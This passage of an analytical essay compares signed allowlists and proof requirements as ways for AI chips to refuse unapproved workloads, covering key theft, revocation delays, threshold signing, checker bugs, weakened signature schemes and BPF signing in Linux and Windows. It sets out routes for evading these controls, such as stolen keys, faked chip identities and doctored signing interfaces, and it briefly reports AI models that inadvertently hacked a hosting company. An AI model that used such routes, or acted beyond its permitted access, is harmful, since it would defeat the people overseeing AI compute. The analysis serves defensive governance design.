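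Even then, a revocation works only once it reaches the machine. On PCs this can be slow, even when owners have nothing to gain from delay. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows' startup program in January 2022, but the flawed version still had a valid signature. Administrators had to block it manually, and many never did. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that spies used the old version against diplomats in Central Asia in early 2026. The certificate behind it expired that October, but PCs continue to accept the program unless somebody has added the certificate to their blocked list.

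Other old programs have lasted even longer. SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) describes eleven that most PCs still accepted for the same reason, and Harper's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* (2026) puts the exposure at more than a decade. According to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026), a certificate used to authorise changes to the blocked list expired in June 2026, and PCs without its replacement start normally but no longer receive new revocations.

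AI chips in the most secure data centres would have no outside connection. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the network that holds a laboratory's most sensitive models is isolated from every external network, so somebody would have to bring each revocation in. An owner using the stolen key would not do that, though an honest laboratory would do it promptly.

Expiring licences, which Petrie and Aarne propose, limit this delay, but they don't shorten the time before anyone notices the theft. If an authority took 18 months to discover a stolen key, as eMudhra did to discover its weak ones, and its chips had three-month licences, a thief could use the key for up to 21 months. The authority would also have to sign licences and programs with different keys, or the thief could renew the licences.

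### The arithmetic of custody

Suppose that each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. If an authority gives keys to five companies and accepts a signature from any of them, a thief needs only one key, and the yearly chance that at least one is stolen rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. With 50 companies, it would be 64%.

Threshold approval reverses this. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, so the chance of exactly three thefts in a year is:

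10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.0077%

Adding the much smaller chances of four or five thefts gives about 0.008%, or one year in roughly 13,000.

That figure holds only if the parties replace their keys every year. Otherwise a thief can keep one stolen key and wait to steal more. Over ten years without replacement, each key has an 18% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves collect at least three is 4.6%, compared with 0.08% with yearly replacement.

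Independence is the weaker assumption. The table adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a single event that exposes every key.

| Keys a thief needs | Yearly risk from independent thefts | Yearly risk with the shared event added |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 2.5% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| All five | About 1 in 300 million | 0.5% |

Requiring all five signatures instead of three barely reduces the risk, because almost all of the risk remaining in the last two rows comes from the shared event. Requiring all five also means that losing any one key stops every approval.

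A flaw in shared software can compromise several keys at once. If eight keys each had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, all eight would fail in the same year about once in 39 trillion years. But one mistake in one script made all eight of eMudhra's keys weak, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Location can also matter. Realtek and JMicron, whose certificates Stuxnet used, had offices in the same Taiwanese science park.

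Attackers can also defeat a signing threshold without stealing any keys. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a large transfer. The approvers all relied on the same web interface, which the attackers had altered to show a harmless transaction while each person signed the malicious one. To guard against this, parties that approve programs for AI chips would need to compute each program's hash on separate machines with different software.

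Coercion is harder to prevent by design. One government could order every key holder within its borders to sign or to hand over the key. Spreading the holders over rival countries helps, but it also leads to more vetoes. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to equipment when they call for two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency (NSA) rule.

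The 2% is only an assumption, and AI may be making it too low. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

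None of these reports describes the theft of a signing key, but the estimated risk depends heavily on how likely theft is. If the yearly chance of theft per key rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the risk of losing at least three keys out of five would grow about 110-fold, from 0.008% to 0.86%. That is still far below the 10% risk with a single key.

Authorities can keep a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. This makes the key harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module can still request signatures. It is safest to keep the key where no networked computer can reach it, but this is practical only if people rarely need to use it.

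### Which keys a proof requirement still needs

Under a proof requirement, no key approves workloads, so nothing a thief could steal from the offices connected with the scheme would directly get a rejected program accepted.

Updating the specification still requires a key, though, and stealing that key would be just as useful. The thief could sign a specification with no rules, which would give every program a trivial proof. The key that signs the chip's firmware updates, which a signed allowlist also needs, is equally valuable because a thief could use it to replace the proof checker with one that accepts everything.

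A key that signs specifications is easier to protect than one that signs programs because it is used less often. An authority that approved 21,000 programs a day, about as many as Apple's App Store receives, would have to connect its signing key to an automated system. A specification might change only four times a year, so its key holders could meet in person, check the new text and sign it on machines that have never been connected to a network.

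Both schemes also need each chip to have a private key that identifies it. The chip uses this key to sign reports about itself, for example to show a customer or inspector that it's genuine and has the check switched on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's reported location. A stolen key could also make an unrestricted machine look compliant, though it would not make a genuine chip run a program it had rejected.

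Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, used the same identity key in many of them. In October 2026 it discovered that an attacker had obtained this key through its website, so counterfeits could pass its online test. Because the factory writes the key into memory that nobody can erase, Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 unsold devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

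Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from a theft. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a key from a TPM, the security chip in a PC, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If extracting one from an AI chip were no harder, a false identity would cost about as much as the chip. At $20,000 each, 10,000 false identities would cost $200 million, or less if the attackers got faster with practice. But the manufacturer needs a master key to certify the identities, and a thief who stole it could fake as many compliant chips as they liked.

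### A soundness bug compared with a stolen key

An attacker who finds a soundness bug in the proof checker may be able to run any program, just like the holder of a stolen key. Finding one doesn't require a break-in, because a proof checker that everyone is supposed to trust has to be public, so anyone can search it for mistakes. People using AI found at least five in Lean's official checker in one summer. The signature check can have an equivalent bug, as Java's did, but it has much less code to search.

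Public code lets defenders search for flaws too. The makers of a checker can run the same AI systems on it before they put it on any chip, pay rewards for flaws, and prove that the checker is correct. An authority can't remove the danger of theft by studying its key, so it has to guard the key for as long as any chip accepts its signatures. An unverified checker with thousands of lines of code seems more dangerous than a well-guarded key, but a small checker that has been proved correct may well be safer.

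Exploitation of a flaw in the checker is also easier to detect afterwards than use of a stolen key, since a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. A forged proof contains a false step, which investigators who have a copy can find by running the proof through a second checker or a corrected version of the first. This works only if the chip keeps a record of what it has run and the second checker does not share the flaw.

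A flaw in the checker is also less disruptive to repair than a stolen key. The authority has to sign every harmless program again with a new key after a theft, whereas harmless programs' proofs normally remain valid once the checker is fixed, though a few may have relied on the faulty rule by accident.

However, the corrected checker reaches the chip as a firmware update, which the chip accepts only if it is signed. A proof requirement therefore relies on a key when its checker fails. An owner exploiting the bug will resist the update as a thief would resist a revocation, so the chip needs rollback protection and expiring licences here too. A manufacturer that built the checker permanently into the circuits could not repair it.

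### If the signature scheme itself is weak

With most signature schemes, an attacker could in principle calculate the secret key from the public key in each chip, but this would take far too much computing to be practical. If somebody found a fast method, they could obtain every key of that type without stealing any. Threshold approval would not help if all the parties used the same scheme.

This danger became more concrete on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program would not remove them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These newer schemes are designed to withstand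 quantum computers.

The statement doesn't name an algorithm or mention signatures, so it doesn't establish whether anyone could forge a signature or what resources that would take. Both companies are withholding their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum schemes by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Others have tried to infer more from an NSA advisory of December 2, which told operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use and gave examples to look for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. That would affect both Ed25519, which TweetNaCl uses, and one of the most common forms of ECDSA. He thinks RSA (an older scheme) and P-384 (a larger curve) might serve as stopgaps.

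Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA had already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so he would expect the advisory to include them even without a new attack. Garrett adds later evidence that Chrome will soon stop trusting certificate authorities' intermediate keys on the 256-bit curve P-256 but will still accept 2,048-bit RSA, which standard estimates rate as weaker. Old recommendations don't explain that choice, so Valsorda's reading now looks more likely, at least for P-256. RSA may not be safe either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who told people after receiving a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

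For a signed allowlist on AI chips, the main problem would be hardware that can't change its signature scheme. Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. The NSA told operators in its advisory to decide what to do about equipment they can't update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Even after a chip gains a stronger scheme, Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once the chip trusts no vulnerable key, because an attacker will forge the weakest signature it accepts.

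The leading replacement is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its mathematics is newer and less tested. Earlier the same week, Anthropic published a separate result about lattices that has no practical effect but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long term.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July result that did more damage to another scheme, HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. The company's Mythos Preview model found an attack that cut the expected effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had yet deployed it.

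Hash-based signatures avoid this kind of mathematics. In the simplest version, the signer prepares two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a program's hash and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The chip hashes the revealed numbers and compares them with the published values. Forging a signature for a different program would require at least one number that the signer has not revealed, and nobody knows how to recover that number from its hash. A signed allowlist already relies on a secure hash function to identify programs, so the scheme adds almost no new assumption.

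Each set of secrets can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secret numbers. The standard schemes LMS and XMSS therefore combine many one-time sets under a single short public key. With 2²⁰ sets, an authority that signed 21,000 programs a day would run out after 50 days, though larger arrangements exist. The signer must also keep a record of which sets it has used, and restoring an old backup could cause it to reuse one. Another NIST standard, SLH-DSA, doesn't need this record. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but the difference hardly matters for a program of several megabytes.

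A proof requirement would suit the simpler schemes better because checking an ordinary proof involves no cryptography and only updates need signatures. At four new specifications a year, 1,024 one-time sets would last 256 years.

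## What is gained by requiring both a signature and a proof?

A chip could require every program to have both a signature and a proof, or accept any program that has either one. The tests could also work in sequence, with a trusted service checking each proof and signing the programs that pass, or an authority signing only the specification and letting anyone supply proofs.

| Arrangement | What an attacker must defeat | Harmless code lost | Signing key worth stealing |
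|---|---|---|---|
| Chip requires both | The signers and the proof check | Code that fails either test | The program key, but only with a way past the proof check |
| Chip accepts either | The signers or the proof check, whichever is easier | Only code that fails both tests | The program key, which is enough by itself |
| Service checks proofs and signs | The service's proof check or the protection of its key | Code without a proof | The service's key, which is in constant use |
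| Authority signs the specification | The chip's proof check or the approval of specifications | Code without a proof | The specification key, which is rarely used |

An attacker can get past the signature check by deceiving the signers or stealing their key, and past the proof check by finding a gap in the specification or a soundness bug. The last column leaves out the firmware update key, which every arrangement needs.

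### Error rates when the tests combine

Suppose people submit 1,000 harmful programs and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers wrongly sign 5% of the harmful programs and refuse 10% of the harmless ones. The proof check wrongly accepts 2% of the harmful programs, and 20% of the harmless ones have no proof. These rates are invented. Suppose also the errors are independent, so a harmful program that reviewers sign is no more likely than other harmful programs to pass the proof check, and a harmless program that they refuse is no more likely than other harmless ones to lack a proof.

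| Rule | Harmful programs accepted | Harmless programs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 50 | 100 |
| Proof only | 20 | 200 |
| Both required | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 | 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 280 |
| Either sufficient | 1,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 69 | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 |

The two checks probably do not fail independently. Reviewers who know that a program has a valid proof may read it less carefully, and if a trick is one that nobody has thought of, reviewers will miss it and the specification will not cover it. If the 20 harmful programs that pass the proof check are all among the 50 that reviewers sign, requiring both lets in 20, the same number as the proof alone. Wrongful refusals can overlap too. If every harmless program that reviewers refuse also lacks a proof, requiring both turns away 200 harmless programs instead of 280.

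Attackers can also run a public proof checker themselves, so a competent attacker will submit only programs that pass it. The reviewers are then the only real obstacle, and the attacker's chance of success is closer to 5% than 0.1%.

The arithmetic also holds only if both tests are for the same harm. If the specification covers only memory access, a well-written program for a forbidden training run will pass the proof check every time. Requiring both tests would then admit 50 of 1,000 such programs, the same as reviewers alone, while accepting either would admit all 1,000. Accepting either is reasonable only if each test is good enough by itself.

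### Why Linux users wanted signatures as well as a safety check

Linux is the closest working example of requiring both, because a signed BPF program must still pass the verifier. But the verifier mostly checks programs without a supplied proof, and signatures are optional by default.

The verifier keeps a program within certain limits, but it doesn't check whether anyone approved the program to run on the machine. A BPF program that sent copies of network traffic to an outsider might obey every memory rule. *Hornet*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a security module that Boscaccy developed for users with this concern. Some want to lock down production machines. Others have to show auditors that the programs they load match what their developers built, or want to catch tampering between the build and the load. Hornet offers no protection if somebody steals the signing key.

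Boscaccy also wanted signatures to work against a hostile root user, someone who controls the machine's most powerful account. In a 2025 exchange, *Add support for signing BPF programs*, he said his earlier patches had solved precisely this issue. This case is the closest to AI chips, where the person with full control of the machine may be the one the rule is meant to restrain.

Signatures can also limit the damage from mistakes in the verifier. In September 2026, Linux developers fixed several independent flaws that had let unsafe programs pass, some of which could have led to corrupted kernel memory, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026). On a machine that also required signatures, an attacker would have needed a signed program that exploited one of these flaws. Linux checks the signature before most of the safety analysis, so a policy can reject unsigned programs before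 the verifier's most complicated code examines them. An AI chip that required both a signature and a proof could protect its proof checker in the same way. If it accepted either one, it would have to check proofs from strangers.

A newer use shows why a safety check may not be enough. Cisco and OpenAI recently announced Shirudo, a Linux security platform built on BPF (Bisi, 2026, *Shirudo*). It distributes small BPF programs that block attacks on known flaws until operators can install a repaired kernel. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in *shirudo*, give the example of the CopyFail flaw, for which a BPF-based mitigation took 26 to 30 hours to cover one operator's machines. They think that is too slow now that attackers use AI. In their design, AI agents write the mitigations, a human operator's organisation signs them, and a BPF program that starts early refuses other attempts to load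 BPF code, even from root. A mitigation can block actions across the machine. One that blocked the wrong actions could still pass the verifier, because it might never touch the wrong memory.

### The dispute over when the result should be visible

In Linux 6.18, the kernel checked the signature on a small loader program and consulted the security modules before the loader checked the real program. In the 2025 argument that Alden describes, Singh kept asking which policy needed anything more, since an administrator could already refuse all unsigned programs. Moore wanted users to be free to write their own policies and had no single one in mind. Singh maintained that a trusted loader that checks the rest is equivalent to one signature over everything. Another developer, James Bottomley, argued that every integrity condition should be satisfied by the time a security module had to decide.

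If every loader worked correctly, the order affected the logs but not which programs ran. Boscaccy (2026), in *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, complained that a log entry could show a verified signature when the kernel had verified only the loader. In June, Moore (2026) added in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* that administrators could not easily tell whether a particular loader's check had a bug, especially if another company supplied the loader without source code.

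Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into Linux, refused to take Hornet because BPF's developers had rejected it. In the same thread, he also saw no point in having a module check whether a signature had passed, since a program that fails the check doesn't load (Torvalds, 2026). He was right about failed signatures, but Linux also loads unsigned programs and accepts signatures from many keys, so a module that enforces a policy has to check whether a program is signed and with which key.

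The BPF developers had already begun to compromise. In May, under the heading "One signing scheme, please", *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (Singh, 2026) proposed showing modules the result and moving the loader's check into the kernel's own code. In June, Borkmann posted the simpler design, in which the kernel checks one signature over everything before any module decides. The BPF developers adopted it in July. In *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Moore (2026) was surprised because Singh and Starovoitov had argued so strongly against this, but he called it a significant improvement. Borkmann answered that he had been looking for a simpler model and hoped for a compromise.

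This settled Bottomley's complaint, but a module still makes its first decision before the verifier has finished, when "verified" means only that the signature is valid. A module can record that a program passed both tests only at a second opportunity, after the program has loaded. According to an automated review of a July draft, *Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, Moore also formally objected to where the first decision now takes place. The kernel has already set aside memory for the program and copied it in before a policy can refuse it. The final version still kept the decision inside the verifier.

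The redesign also did not settle whose signatures should count. Whoever loads a program chooses the keyring, or set of keys, that the kernel checks it against. An attacker with root access could create a key, sign a harmful program with it, choose a keyring that contains it and get the result "verified". Modules can check what kind of keyring the kernel used, so a careful policy would catch this. In August 2026 Borkmann proposed a separate keyring for BPF, which operators would fill as the machine starts and then seal. A chip meant to restrain its owner would need something similar, because an owner who could choose the accepted key could approve any program.

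### Check first, sign afterwards

Microsoft's version of BPF for Windows puts the safety check before the signature. In the original design (Microsoft, 2021), a verifier called PREVAIL ran outside the Windows kernel in a protected process. The kernel accepted its result because the verifier itself was signed with a trusted key. Windows then immediately compiled the BPF program into machine code.

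That last step fails on computers that use a Windows feature called Hypervisor-protected Code Integrity, which lets the kernel run only code with a trusted signature. Microsoft's *Towards debuggability and secure deployments of eBPF programs on Windows* (2022) introduced another method for these computers. The developer compiles a program to BPF instructions, and the verifier tries to show that the program is safe and will finish. If it succeeds, a tool translates each BPF instruction into equivalent C, and an ordinary compiler turns the result into a Windows driver, which is then signed. According to eBPF for Windows' *Native Code Generation of eBPF and signed PE Images*, developers can use a test key, but production drivers need a signature from Microsoft's keys. When the driver loads, the BPF software on the machine confirms that it passed verification.

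Microsoft acknowledged that this slows deployment, but reported that some customers thought the delay worthwhile. Developers also benefit, because they learn about a failed check while building the program instead of when a user tries to load it. Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* describes the older method, compilation on the user's machine, as being deprecated.

The verifier checks BPF instructions, but the signature covers the machine code generated from them, so the trusted computing base includes the translation tool and the C compiler, as well as the protection of the signing key. What the signature means also depends on what else the key signs. In the process described in Microsoft's 2022 article, these programs go through the normal signing process for drivers, and ordinary drivers don't have to pass the BPF verifier. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver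 security*, announced that Windows would by default load only drivers that had passed Microsoft's own compatibility programme, apart from an explicit list of exceptions. Even so, a chip that relied on a signature as evidence of a proof would need a key that signed only proven programs.

Microsoft imagined a service that would verify BPF programs, build them into drivers and sign the drivers. With a similar service for AI chips, the chip would only have to check a signature. The service could run several proof checkers from different teams and sign only what all of them accepted. It could also repair a faulty checker within hours, without waiting for every chip to install new firmware. But the repair would not cancel signatures already issued, so the service would have to recheck its old proofs and revoke any programs that failed.

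The service could also refuse to sign a program that has a valid proof. The developer could publish the program and proof so that others could confirm the refusal was unjustified, but the chip still wouldn't run the program. If the authority signs only the specification, nobody can block an individual program in this way. But each chip then needs its own proof checker, which is difficult to repair in the field.

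### Proofs that the right people gave permission

A proof can also concern permission rather than behaviour. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) presents a system in which anyone making a request must submit a proof that the request is authorised. Signed statements serve as the proof's starting assumptions.

Suppose that a chip's rule is to run a program if the regulator says it may run. The regulator has signed the statement "If the testing laboratory says a program may run, then it may run." The laboratory has signed "Program *P* may run." The developer sends both statements with a short proof:

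1. The laboratory's signature is valid, so the laboratory says that *P* may run.
2. The regulator's signature is valid, so the regulator says that whatever the laboratory permits may run.
3. From these two statements, the regulator says that *P* may run.
4. By the chip's rule, the chip may run *P*.

The chip checks the two signatures and confirms that each step of the proof follows. It doesn't have to search for a chain of permissions itself. No procedure could do that in every case, because none can settle every question in Appel and Felten's logic, but checking a finished proof is simple. The logic can express several existing systems, including X.509 certificates, and *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2002) later extended the method to control access to web pages. On a chip, this method would let the regulator appoint a second laboratory,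 or require two to agree, by signing a new statement, without changing the chip's circuits or software.

This is still a signed allowlist, though a very flexible one. The proof shows that the right keys signed the right statements, but it shows nothing about what *P* does. If a thief signs a statement with the laboratory's key, a proof that uses that statement is still valid.

The same proof checker could handle both proofs about code and proofs of permission. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* notes that its very small checker, built for proofs about machine code, would also be useful for proofs of permission. A chip might then run *P* if there is a proof that *P* stays inside its own memory and the regulator says that *P*'s purpose is acceptable. The chip's rule would have to distinguish "there is a proof that *P* is safe" from "the regulator says that *P* is safe". If the chip accepted the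 second in place of the first, the regulator, or anyone who stole its key, could waive the proof with a signature.

Tegmark and Omohundro allow for combining signatures and proofs. Their "provable contracts" are rules that secure hardware checks before a device acts. The checks may involve signatures, proofs about code, or zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. Other contracts would govern changes to these rules, for example by setting a voting procedure, much like threshold approval of a specification. Their rule for GPUs is stricter because it requires a proof, which a signature alone could not replace.
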